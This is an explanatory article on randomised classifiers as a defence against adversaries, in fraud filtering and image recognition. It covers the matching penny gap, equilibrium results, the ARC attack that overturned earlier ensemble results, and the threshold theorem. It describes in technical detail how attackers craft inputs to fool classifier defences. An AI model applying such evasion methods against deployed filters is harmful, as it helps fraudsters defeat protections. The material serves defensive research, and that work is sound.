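# Randomised classifiers as a defence against adversaries: when chance makes a system harder to game

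## Classifiers, adversaries and the places where chance can enter

A classifier is a rule that labels each input, for example marking an email as spam or an order as fraudulent. A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label. A randomised classifier, sometimes called stochastic or probabilistic, gives each input a probability of each label and then draws the label by chance, so the same order, submitted twice, may pass once and fail once. This is of interest mainly when the inputs come from people who profit from a wrong label, because a person who can work out exactly what a rule accepts can submit exactly that. Researchers in machine learning, computer security and game theory have studied randomisation as a defence against such people, but their results conflict on how much it helps.

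An online shop's fraud filter uses a model to compute a score for each order, usually an estimate of the probability that the order is fraudulent. The shop sets a threshold, and the filter flags orders that score above it and lets the others through. *Transaction risk prevention*, a help page from the payment company Stripe, describes a system that gives each payment a risk level and a score and blocks high-risk payments by default.

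Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive the threshold for a filter that runs in production at Amazon. They compare the expected profit of passing an order with that of sending it to a human investigator. Let v be the price of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that the shop loses on a fraud it lets through, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Passing an order whose probability of fraud is s earns v·m with probability 1 − s and loses v·d with probability s. Investigating costs c in every case, and f on top if the customer turns out to be honest. Passing is the better choice as long as

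s < 1 − (v·d − c) / (v·(m + d) + f).

The limit is about 0.14 for a $500 pair of shoes and about 0.43 for a $50 pair, using invented but plausible numbers (a 10 per cent margin, d = 0.9, $5 for an investigation and $20 for the annoyance).

This rule is deterministic. A $500 order at 0.13 always passes and one at 0.15 never does, so a fraudster who finds the limit can keep orders just under it. Butler and colleagues observe that people looking to commit fraud "poke" around a system for holes, and they expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below the boundary. Their remedy, which is also deterministic, is to give orders closer to the boundary more weight when they update the model, so the rule shifts after the fraudsters have revealed themselves. The shop could also randomise the limit in advance, for example by drawing a new threshold for each $500 order, uniformly between 0.10 and 0.18.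 An order that scores 0.12 would then pass with probability 0.75, and one that scores 0.17 with probability 0.125.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A shop, for example, may pass an order, investigate it, ask the customer for more proof, or cancel it. A randomised classifier is a policy whose only actions are the labels, which in the simplest case are accept and reject.

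### Where the randomness can sit

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic classifier as a function from inputs to labels and a randomised one as a function from inputs to probability distributions over labels. If h(x, y) is the probability that the classifier h gives input x the label y, and y is the true label, then the expected error on that input is 1 − h(x, y). For example, a filter that passes an honest order with probability 0.7 has an expected error of 0.3 on that order.

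Many randomised classifiers consist of a family of deterministic classifiers and a probability distribution over the family. The probability that an input receives a given label is the total probability of the members that assign it that label. In a mixture, also called a randomised ensemble, the family is a few trained models, and the owner picks one to apply according to fixed probabilities. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, treat a mixture as a policy that switches among classifiers from one input to the next. The members can also share a single score and differ only in the threshold they apply to it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) describes this kind of randomised threshold by a probability density over thresholds, and a deterministic classifier is the special case in which one threshold has all the probability.

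Adding noise also selects a classifier at random, though less visibly. Weight noise adds random numbers to a neural network's parameters before each use, and input noise adds them to the input. In both cases, each draw of the noise yields a slightly different deterministic classifier. The shop can also leave the model unchanged and randomise the output, for instance by sending an investigator a random few of the orders that passed.

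Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the input, but despite its name, its ideal form is a deterministic classifier. It classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and with enough copies the vote comes out the same way nearly every time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the method as replacing a deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one.

If a single order arrives only once, two filters that give it the same probability of passing treat it alike, whatever the source of the chance. Chance can improve a filter only through its effect on somebody trying to game it. Clean accuracy is the share of correct decisions when nobody manipulates the inputs. A mixture's clean accuracy is the weighted average of its members' clean accuracies, so it cannot exceed that of the best member. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) show more generally,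 in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, that without an adversary the lowest achievable error is the same with or without randomisation.

### Two kinds of adversary

Most research on robust neural networks assumes an opponent who may move an input anywhere within a fixed distance ε, free of charge, and who counts every error as a success. Image recognition is the standard setting, with ε small enough that a person would not notice the change. Adversarial risk is the expected error when each input sits at the worst point within the opponent's reach:

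R(h) = E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of (1 − h(x′, y)) ].

Here d measures distance, and E averages over the inputs x and true labels y that the classifier encounters. The figure counts only one attempt per input, so it is a long-run error rate. It does not give the chance that an adversary who keeps trying will succeed at least once.

A fraudster is a different sort of opponent, who has to pay for things like an aged account or a delivery address that matches the stolen card, and who gains nothing when the filter flags somebody else's honest order. Strategic classification is the study of how people change their features, at a cost, to obtain a favourable label. In the model in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), a person moves from x to x′ only if the move raises the chance of acceptance by more than its cost, measured as a fraction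 of the value of acceptance. If several moves meet this condition, the person chooses the one with the highest chance of acceptance. For example, raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.6 is worth 0.4, so someone who would have to spend 0.5 to do it stays put. Strategic risk is the expected error after everyone has made the moves that are worth making.

In Braverman and Garg's small example of a deterministic rule, features run from 1 to 100, people at 50 or above are qualified, and each step upwards costs a third of the value of acceptance. If the owner sets the threshold at 50, unqualified people at 48 and 49 climb to it, while someone at 47 has nothing to gain because three steps cost as much as acceptance is worth. Raising the threshold to 52 restores perfect accuracy, but qualified people at 50 and 51 must now climb to be accepted. Their climb gives the owner no new information, so Braverman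 and Garg count its cost against the rule.

Choosing between these two models means making an empirical claim about which opponents a system will face, and a wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured this loss for deterministic image classifiers in *Adversaries With Incentives*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to withstand an opponent who wants any error. It classified 45.5 per cent of images correctly under that attack and 79.8 per cent without an attack, compared with 93.1 per cent for an ordinary network without an attack. Against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong label per class, the hardened network averaged 69.9 per cent. An owner who prepares for the worst possible opponent but meets a milder one gives up accuracy for unneeded protection.

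Randomness also affects the two opponents differently. An opponent who can change inputs without effort or money will always try something, so randomness can only make the attempt fail some of the time. If each change takes effort or money, randomness may deter the opponent from trying at all.

### What the attacker knows

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it. Black-box attackers know little or nothing, though they may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; they might know a network's architecture but not its parameters.

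"Full knowledge" of a randomised classifier may or may not include the result of the next draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the model and the probabilities and can query the classifier without limit, but cannot know or influence the draw. The formula for adversarial risk includes this assumption. For a mixture, the error 1 − h(x′, y) is an average over the members, so the attacker must choose a single x′ for all of them before the draw. An attacker who saw the draw first could choose a separate x′ for each member, and would always face a deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the risk is never higher when the attacker chooses before seeing the draw than after, and they call the difference at a given input the matching penny gap.

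Keeping the draw secret is therefore a security requirement. NIST lists control over the source code among the capabilities an attacker may have, and gives the random number generator as one example of what such an attacker might modify.

A query attacker sees only the classifier's outputs and has to learn the rule from them. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, this attacker collects inputs together with the labels they received and trains a copy of the filter. They prove that if the owner could learn a deterministic classifier efficiently from data, the attacker can copy it efficiently to any desired precision. But a copy of a random mixture of classifiers can remain imperfect however much data the attacker gathers. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, also point out that an attacker who is unsure of the exact classifier has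 to alter each spam message or malicious file more heavily to get the same share past the filter. Attackers randomise as well, for example by padding spam with random dictionary words.

### Matching pennies

An attacker who knows everything except the draw faces the same problem as a player in an old two-person game. Each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, then both reveal their coins. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues apply this game to classification. The owner has two classifiers, f1 and f2, that both label an unaltered order correctly. One permitted change fools f1 and another fools f2, but no permitted change fools both. The attacker wins by preparing for the classifier that the owner uses. The table gives the attacker's payoff, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

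| | Attacker targets f1 | Attacker targets f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner uses f1 | 1 | 0 |
| Owner uses f2 | 0 | 1 |

If the owner always uses f1 and the attacker knows it, the attacker targets f1 and wins every time, and the same goes for f2. If the owner instead uses f1 with probability p, targeting f1 wins with probability p and targeting f2 wins with probability 1 − p. An attacker who knows p can therefore win with the larger of these two probabilities, which is smallest at p = ½, where both equal ½. The owner can announce that the coin is fair and the attacker will still win only half the time, but if the coin lands on f1 with probability ½ + δ, an attacker who knows this can win with probability ½ + δ. A probability distribution over a player's options is called a mixed strategy. When both players choose by tossing fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair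 of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues give a numerical example that fits the fraud filter if the labels stand for fraudulent and honest orders. Half of all orders are fraudulent and sit at the point 0 on a line; the honest half is split equally between −1 and +1. The filter f1 accepts only orders to the left of −½, and f2 only those to the right of +½. Without an attacker, each filter wrongly rejects one of the two honest groups and has an error of ¼. Suppose an attacker of the free-moving kind can shift any order by up to 1. Against f1, the attacker moves the frauds to −1, where they pass, and the honest orders from −1 to 0, where they fail, so the error rises to 1. By symmetry, the same is true of f2. If the shop tosses a fair coin to choose between the filters, the attacker can still get every honest order rejected by moving it to 0, but has to guess whether to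 send each fraud left or right, and half of these guesses fail. The adversarial risk falls to ¾. This is better than using either filter alone, but a shop that accepted everything would err only on the fraudulent half, for a risk of ½.

A minimax strategy is one whose worst case against a fully informed opponent is least bad. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving first is typically no disadvantage if both sides can randomise.

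With a classifier, the owner moves first because the filter is in place before the attacker chooses an input. Moving first is a disadvantage when choices are deterministic. In the example on the line, the shop has an error of 1 if it commits to f1 or f2 and the attacker responds, but only ½ if the attacker commits to sending all frauds to the right and the shop then picks f1. If both sides can randomise, the error is ¾ in either order, and Meunier and colleagues prove under mild conditions that order does not affect the achievable risk in the general adversarial game. Rota Bulò and colleagues instead have both sides move simultaneously, each drawing from a distribution.

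In strategic classification, the owner moves first by definition. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a Stackelberg competition in which a Jury, the owner, publishes a classifier and a Contestant responds to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses that definition. The Jury in the original game publishes a deterministic rule, but Braverman and Garg let it publish probabilities, so people deciding whether to change their features know the distribution but not which classifier they will face. Their model assumes that the owner keeps to the announced probabilities after everyone has responded, which raises the problem of commitment.

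## Choosing at random among several classifiers

A mixture of classifiers can have a lower adversarial risk than any of its members, because the attacker must choose one input before a classifier is drawn, and that input may fool only some of them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues derive an exact formula for this gain.

### The matching penny gap

Take an input x with true label y, and call a member vulnerable there if at least one change within the attacker's reach makes it err. Let V be the total probability of the vulnerable members, and let S be the largest total probability of members that a single change fools together. The matching penny gap at this input is

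π(x, y) = V − S.

Suppose a mixture has three members, each chosen with probability ⅓ and all vulnerable at x. If one change fools the first two but no change fools all three, then V is 1, S is ⅔ and the gap is ⅓. The gap is zero if one change fools every vulnerable member, which is always the case when only one member is vulnerable.

The mixture's risk follows in a few steps. A single member's adversarial risk is the share of inputs at which it is vulnerable. The average of these risks, weighted by the members' probabilities, is therefore the average of V over all inputs, and this is how often an attacker would win after seeing the draw. An attacker who has to choose first wins with the total probability of the members that the chosen input fools, and the best choice brings this to S (or arbitrarily close to it, if the family is infinite). The mixture's risk is thus the average of S. Since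 S = V − π,

R(mixture) = p₁·R(h₁) + … + p_M·R(h_M) − E[π(x, y)],

where p₁ to p_M are the probabilities of the M members h₁ to h_M.

The two filters on the line in the previous section each had a risk of 1. On the fraudulent half of the orders, no single shift fooled both filters, so the gap was ½. On the honest half, one shift fooled both, so the gap was zero. The average gap was ¼, and subtracting it from 1 gives the risk of ¾ found earlier.

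That example was a weak case for mixing, because a shop that accepted everything did better still. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an example in which an even mixture of two straight-line classifiers beats every straight-line classifier. It has four points in the plane, and the attacker can move each by up to 1:

- A, at (0, 1), has a positive label and half of the probability.
- B, at (−2.7, 1.1), C, at (2.7, 1.1), and D, at (0, −2), have negative labels and a sixth each.

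A straight-line classifier labels a point x by the sign of w·x + b, where w = (w₁, w₂) has length 1. It protects a point from the attack if the point is on the correct side of the line and more than 1 away from it. Protecting A requires w₂ + b > 1, and protecting D requires 2w₂ − b > 1. Adding the two gives w₂ > ⅔. Protecting B requires 2.7w₁ − 1.1w₂ − b > 1, and adding the condition for A gives 2.7w₁ > 2 + 0.1w₂, so w₁ must exceed about 0.765. Then w₁² + w₂² would be more than 1.03, which is impossible because w has length 1. So no line can protect A, B and D together, and by symmetry none can protect A, C and D. A line also cannot protect A, B and C, because A lies almost directly between the other two. Since A has half of the probability, the lowest risk a line can achieve is ⅓, by protecting A and one other point.

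The classifier f1 protects A and B, and its mirror image, f2, protects A and C. The table shows the error of each under attack.

| Point | Share of inputs | f1 | f2 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Adversarial risk | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

At B and C, the mixture averages a success and a failure, so it gains nothing overall. The whole gain comes from D, where a move up and to the right fools f1 and a move up and to the left fools f2. To fool both, the attacker would have to move D up by 1.05, slightly farther than the attacker can move it. The gap at D is ½, and D has a sixth of the probability, so the average gap is 1/12, which is the difference between ⅓ and ¼.

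### How large the gap has to be

Randomising can reduce the risk from 1 to 0, the largest possible gain. In another of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' constructions, all the data sit at the origin with the label 1. The family contains one straight-line classifier for each direction, each with its boundary at distance ε from the origin. The attacker can fool any one of them, but only by moving the full distance ε straight towards its boundary. Each classifier alone therefore has a risk of 1. That move fools no other classifier, so if the owner draws the direction uniformly, any single move succeeds with probability zero and the risk falls to 0. With M directions instead of infinitely many, it falls to 1/M.

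This result depends on the attacker's reach exactly matching the distance to the boundaries. In the plane, an attacker with 10 per cent more reach could fool every classifier whose boundary faces within about 25 degrees of the chosen direction, raising the risk to about 0.14. A rule that always answers 1 would also have no risk here, but it is not in the family.

Classifiers with parallel boundaries are the opposite extreme. In one such family, each member labels a point 1 if it lies within a distance r of the same core region, but r differs between members, so the regions are nested. Moving an outside point into a smaller region also moves it into all the larger ones, and moving an inside point out of a larger region also moves it out of all the smaller ones. One change can therefore always fool every vulnerable member, so the gap is zero everywhere and no mixture of the family can beat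 its best member.

The same argument applies to several thresholds on one score. If any permitted change would get a fraudulent order past a given limit, the change that lowers its score the most will too, so an attacker can use that change whichever limit is drawn. Drawing the fraud limit at random between 0.10 and 0.18 therefore cannot reduce the adversarial risk below that of the best fixed limit in the range. Random thresholds can help only against attackers who are penalised for changes or do not know the rule.

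Between these extremes, a mixture has a lower risk than the best classifier in its family if and only if

E[π(x, y)] > (average risk of the members) − (risk of the best classifier).

The right-hand side is the added risk from sometimes using an inferior member. It is zero when all the members are as good as the best, and then randomising helps whenever the gap is positive. If two members with equal probabilities differ in risk by δ, the average gap has to exceed δ/2 for randomising to help. The members therefore need to be both diverse, so that no single change fools them together, and about equally good.

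Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out the case of two members in full. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, and let P be the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either member but not both with one change. If the owner uses the first member with probability α, the gap at each of these inputs is the smaller of α and 1 − α. The mixture's risk is then

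η(α) = α·η₁ + (1 − α)·η₂ − min(α, 1 − α)·P.

The mixture's risk, plotted against α, is two straight lines that meet at α = ½, so its lowest value is at 0, ½ or 1. The owner should therefore either mix the two evenly or use one alone. Giving the better member a somewhat larger weight can at best match these options. An even mixture has a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − P), which is lower than that of both members exactly when P > |η₁ − η₂|. For example, if the members' risks are 0.5 and 0.6 and P is 0.2, an even mixture has a risk of 0.45. If P is only 0.05, the mixture's risk is 0.525, and the owner should use the first member alone.

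For three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the owner needs to check only a few ways of setting the probabilities: always using one classifier, choosing evenly between two, choosing evenly among all three, or using one half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With more classifiers, the list grows too long to check, but the risk is still a convex function of the probabilities, so a search that improves them step by step cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the true one.

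They also derive the tightest bounds that follow from the members' risks alone. With the members in order of increasing risk, so that η₁ is the lowest, the mixture's risk satisfies

min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ η(mixture) ≤ η_M.

The upper bound means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. A deterministic ensemble, which averages all its members' scores on every input, has no such guarantee. The lower bound means that a mixture of five members with a risk of 0.5 each cannot have a risk below 0.1. It also means that a second member with more than twice the risk of the first is useless. Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest as a rule of thumb that each new member's risk should be at most 1 + 1/m times the previous one's, where m is the number of members so far.

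In practice P tends to be small, because a change that fools one neural network often fools others trained for the same task. Researchers call this transferability.

### What the equilibrium theorems prove

The formula for the gap applies to a given family of classifiers. Earlier research addressed the more general question of whether the contest between owner and attacker has any stable outcome if neither side randomises. Such an outcome would be a pure equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each side plays one fixed strategy.

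Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied the game between a classifier's owner and an attacker when there are two labels. They assume that both classes have data throughout the input space, and they let the owner choose any classifier that takes the sign of a continuous function. If the attacker can move inputs without penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist for a trivial reason. For example, when the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary without changing the owner's best boundary. To exclude such cases, Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, equal to a weight λ between 0 and 1 times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance of the moves.

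Pinot and colleagues prove that with either penalty there is no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed strategies is stable. Take the penalty on the share of inputs moved, and suppose the owner settles on a classifier h1. The attacker's best response is to move every correctly labelled input within reach of the boundary across it, and to leave the rest alone, since moving them would add to the penalty without causing more errors. The strip on the positive side of the boundary now contains only negative inputs, and the strip on the negative side only positive ones. The owner's best reply is a second classifier, h2, that swaps the labels in both strips, but the old attack is no longer the best one against h2. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, the standard method of hardening a network by training it on attacked inputs, can never achieve a perfect defence, because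 a new best attack always appears once the network has adapted.

Their second theorem shows that mixing h1 with h2 does strictly better than h1 alone against an attacker who responds optimally but does not randomise, provided the owner uses h1 with a probability α between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1. Suppose λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9. Against h1 alone, the attacker gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by moving a correctly labelled input that lies near the boundary. Against the mixture, the same move puts the input in a strip where h2 is right, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 and gains 0.7 on average. The attacker could instead try to fool h2 by moving inputs from further away into the strip, but this succeeds with probability 0.1 and carries a penalty of 0.2, for an average loss of 0.1.

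This argument depends on the penalty. The attacker's loss on each such input is 1 − α, which must be smaller than λ, so the guaranteed benefit shrinks to nothing as the penalty for moving inputs approaches zero. The theorem therefore applies to attackers who are penalised for each attempt, and it gives no reason to expect a gain against the unpenalised attackers used in most experiments.

Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise, so the attacker may send each input to a random point within ε. This gives the attacker no extra power against a fixed mixture, since some single point is always at least as good, but it matters when the attacker has to move first. They proved that the order of moves does not affect the achievable risk if the loss is bounded, non-negative and upper semicontinuous in the input (roughly, it may jump upwards at a boundary point but not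 downwards). With two labels, counting errors satisfies this if the network's output is continuous and an input exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Under these assumptions, for any margin, however small, there is also a pair of randomised strategies within that margin of equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the owner mixes a finite set of classifiers, or an infinite family under further compactness and continuity conditions.

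This theorem guarantees that the best randomised strategy is at least as good as the best deterministic one, but not that it is better. Meunier and colleagues did not determine when randomisation is strictly necessary. The matching penny gap condition answers this question for mixtures of classifiers from a given family. If the owner may also use deterministic classifiers from outside that family, the advantage of randomising can disappear, and it always disappears when there are only two labels.

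### Why early results for trained mixtures did not hold up

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method called boosted adversarial training. The owner hardens one network by adversarial training, then trains a second in the ordinary way on images that an attacker has altered to fool the first. The system then chooses between the two at random. On CIFAR-10, choosing the second network with probability 0.2 classified 55 per cent of attacked images correctly, against 42 per cent for the hardened network alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, the figures were 40 and 26 per cent.

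The tests used a version of projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the network's loss (a smooth measure of how wrong the output is), and the attack pulls the image back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance from the original. Since the mixture has no single loss, Pinot and colleagues used the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by the probability of choosing each network. Averaging over the randomness was the accepted way to test a randomised defence, and with only two networks they could compute the average exactly.

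Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can fail to fool any member of a mixture of linear classifiers even when a successful change to the input exists. Each step of the attack is the same as a step against one averaged linear classifier, which need not be in the mixture.

Point D in the four-point example shows how. The two lines lean in opposite directions, and their average points straight up. Moving D up by the full distance of 1 raises its score under each classifier from about −0.59 to −0.03, which is still negative, so both still label it correctly. Moving it the same distance straight towards f1's line would raise f1's score to about 0.41 and make the mixture mislabel D half of the time. Yet the average cross-entropy loss is higher after the upward move, which brings both classifiers close to an error. An evaluator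 who relied on this attack would report no error at D, and a risk of 1/6 for the mixture when the true figure is 1/4.

Dbouk and Shanbhag replaced it with an attack called ARC, which takes the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each member, it finds the shortest way across the boundary and adds a step in that direction to the change built up so far. It keeps the step only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers, they prove that if every member labels the input correctly and a change exists that fools at least one of them, ARC will find such a change. For neural networks, whose boundaries curve, ARC treats each network as linear around the current point and repeats the procedure many times.

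They then trained mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and ran both attacks on them. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each classifier labelled correctly. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the first column lists standard designs for image networks.

| Network and images | One hardened network | Mixture, averaged loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
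| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

In every row, the mixture does clearly better than the single network under the older attack but worse under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted the older attack ten times from random positions, it became slightly weaker, and the first mixture's accuracy rose from 61.10 to 62.95 per cent, as one would expect if the attack is maximising the wrong quantity. They also varied the weights and found that, under ARC, the best choice was always to use the hardened network alone.

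The bounds in the 2023 paper explain why the original figures could not have been right. The second network in these mixtures is trained only on attacks against the first, and Dbouk and Shanbhag report that its adversarial risk is 1. The first network has a risk of about 0.54 on CIFAR-10, so a mixture of the two cannot have a risk below ½, or an accuracy above 50 per cent. With the chosen weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, the formula for two members limits accuracy to 46.5 per cent, even if no change to an image fooled both networks. The reported 61.10 per cent was therefore impossible, and the mixture could have gained less than one percentage point over the first network alone.

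Diversity alone did no better when Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a mixture of three networks from DVERGE, a training method that gives the members different weaknesses. Each network correctly labelled about 87 per cent of the images that an attacker had prepared against one of the others, but failed completely against attacks on itself. The even mixture scored 43.36 per cent under the averaged-loss attack and 14.88 per cent under ARC. The theoretical limit for three members that each have a risk of 1 is 66.7 per cent. A change designed for one network seldom fooled the others, but an attacker who searched for a change that fooled several at once usually found one. The matching penny gap therefore averaged at most about 0.15. The 87 per cent figure suggests a larger gap, but it comes from attacks designed for one network at a time, and only attacks on several networks at once measure the gap.

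### Training the members together

Meunier and colleagues had meanwhile tried a different method, in which the owner trains the members in turn on attacks against the current mixture and adjusts the weights during training. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks outperformed a single hardened network by just over one percentage point. Training took about four times as long for a mixture of two as for a single network, and about twelve times as long for a mixture of four. They evaluated the mixtures with an adapted gradient attack, so the later finding makes even this small gain uncertain. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues list the method among those that ARC showed to be inadequate.

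Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theorems to design a method called BARRE, which builds the mixture one network at a time:

1. The owner hardens the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one.
3. The owner trains the new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network itself.
4. At intervals, the owner recalculates the weights by attacking the mixture, counting how often each member errs, and shifting weight away from those that err most.

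Boosted adversarial training attacked only the first network, so the second was left defenceless. Including the new member in the attack keeps that member's own risk low, while training against the whole mixture tends to make it fail on different inputs from the others. The recalculation in step 4 provably converges to the best weights if the attack is perfect. It can also reveal useless members. When Dbouk and Shanbhag drew at random from five MobileNetV1 networks that a different method had trained to be averaged, the best weight for the last one was zero.

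They compared BARRE with a single hardened network and with a mixture of networks hardened separately from different random starting points. The table gives each one's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, in per cent.

| Network | Members in the mixture | One hardened network | Separately hardened | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
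| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

On CIFAR-100, BARRE improved on the single network by about three to four points. These gains are more credible than the earlier ones because they were measured with an attack designed for mixtures, although a better attack could reduce them. Training the members separately, without BARRE, yields 70 to 90 per cent of the improvement in the table, because it produces members that are about equally good and differ slightly by chance. The theory predicts that such members can only help.

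The gains are nonetheless far from the theoretical limit. If all five ResNet-20 networks had a risk of 0.58, like the first, the lower bound on the mixture's risk would be 0.12, but the measured risk was 0.53. The average matching penny gap was therefore only slightly above 0.05. For most images on which the networks are vulnerable, the attacker still finds one change that fools nearly all of them.

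The clearest practical advantage of a mixture over a deterministic ensemble is that it needs less computation. With four ResNet-18 networks each, a deterministic ensemble that averaged its members' scores and was trained with MRBoost, a leading method for such ensembles, reached 52.15 per cent accuracy under attack, and a mixture trained with BARRE reached 52.13 per cent. The ensemble ran all four networks on every image, using 4.4 billion operations, while the mixture ran only one, using 1.1 billion.

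## When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that every randomised classifier with two labels has a deterministic counterpart whose adversarial risk is no higher. This is consistent with the advantage that Pinot and colleagues proved for mixtures, because in their setting the attacker is penalised for moving inputs, while the proof below assumes no such penalty.

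### The threshold theorem

Let h(x) be the probability that a randomised filter accepts the order x. The filter can produce this probability by drawing a number α uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepting the order if h(x) > α. An order with h(x) = 0.6 passes whenever α is below 0.6, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Any randomised filter with two labels is therefore equivalent to one that applies a random threshold to h(x). If the shop fixes α in advance, the filter becomes deterministic.

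The proof compares the random threshold with all the fixed ones:

1. Take a fraudulent order, and suppose that permitted changes can raise its acceptance probability to 0.6 at most. The attacker's best attempt against the randomised filter succeeds with probability 0.6.
2. Against a fixed threshold, the same change succeeds if the threshold is below 0.6, and if it is higher, no change succeeds. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the attacker's success rate is again 0.6.
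3. Honest orders work the same way in reverse. If the attacker can push an order's acceptance probability down to 0.7, the randomised filter wrongly rejects it with probability 0.3, and 30 per cent of the fixed thresholds reject it.
4. Since the two figures agree for every order, the risk of the randomised filter is the average of the risks of the fixed thresholds.
5. An average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it, so at least one fixed threshold has a risk no higher than that of the randomised filter.

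Writing h_α for the filter with its threshold fixed at α, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues state step 4 as

R(h) ≥ ∫₀¹ R(h_α) dα.

The two sides are equal if h is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers mixtures and the usual kinds of noise. The important step is step 2, where one change is best against every threshold, as with the random fraud limits, so the matching penny gap is zero.

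In the four-point example of the previous section, an even mixture of the lines f1 and f2 had a risk of ¼, and no single line could do better than ⅓. The mixture's probability of a positive label is always 0, ½ or 1, so applying a fixed threshold α to it gives only two different rules. If α is below ½, a point is labelled positive when at least one line labels it positive, and if α is ½ or above, both lines must do so. The table shows the error of each rule under attack.

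| Point | Share of inputs | One vote is enough | Both votes needed | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (positive) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (negative) | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C (negative) | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D (negative) | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Adversarial risk | | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

At D, the attacker can use one change to get a positive vote from either line but not from both, so the rule that requires both votes makes no errors. The region it labels positive is a wedge between the two lines, which is why the search among straight-line classifiers could not find it.

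A deterministic classifier can also match the randomised one in the example where drawing one of infinitely many lines reduced the risk from 1 to 0. Every point in the plane lies on the wrong side of fewer than half of those lines, so a majority vote among them labels every point 1 and has zero risk.

### What the owner has to build

For a mixture, h(x) is the total probability of the members that accept x, so a fixed threshold turns the mixture into a weighted vote. With M equally weighted members, there are M rules to compare, from accepting x if at least one member accepts it to accepting x only if all M do. With unequal weights, there can be up to 2^M rules.

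The theorem guarantees that one of these rules is good enough, but it does not show which one. In the table, the rule that needs only one vote has a risk of ½, although each line alone has a risk of ⅓. A majority vote can also be the wrong choice. Suppose half of all orders are fraudulent and a filter has three members. For every order, the attacker can fool any two members with one change, but never all three. The even mixture has a risk of ⅔, and the majority vote has a risk of 1. If the shop accepts only the orders that all three members accept, no fraud gets through, but the attacker can get every honest order rejected, so the risk is ½. The owner therefore has to measure the candidate rules under attack before choosing one. A weak attack can lead to a bad choice, as it did with trained mixtures.

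The owner also has to be able to run the better rule. A shop that can run only one model per order cannot use a vote, so the mixture may be its best option. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to owners whose set of possible classifiers includes the threshold rules.

Some families of classifiers already contain every weighted vote of their members. This is true if, for any two classifiers in the family, the family also has one that accepts whatever either of them accepts and another that accepts only what both accept. The acceptance regions are then closed under union and intersection. A weighted vote accepts an input when a sufficiently heavy group of members all accept it, so its acceptance region is a union of intersections of the members' regions, and the vote belongs to the family. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that no mixture drawn from such a family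 can beat the family's best deterministic classifiers.

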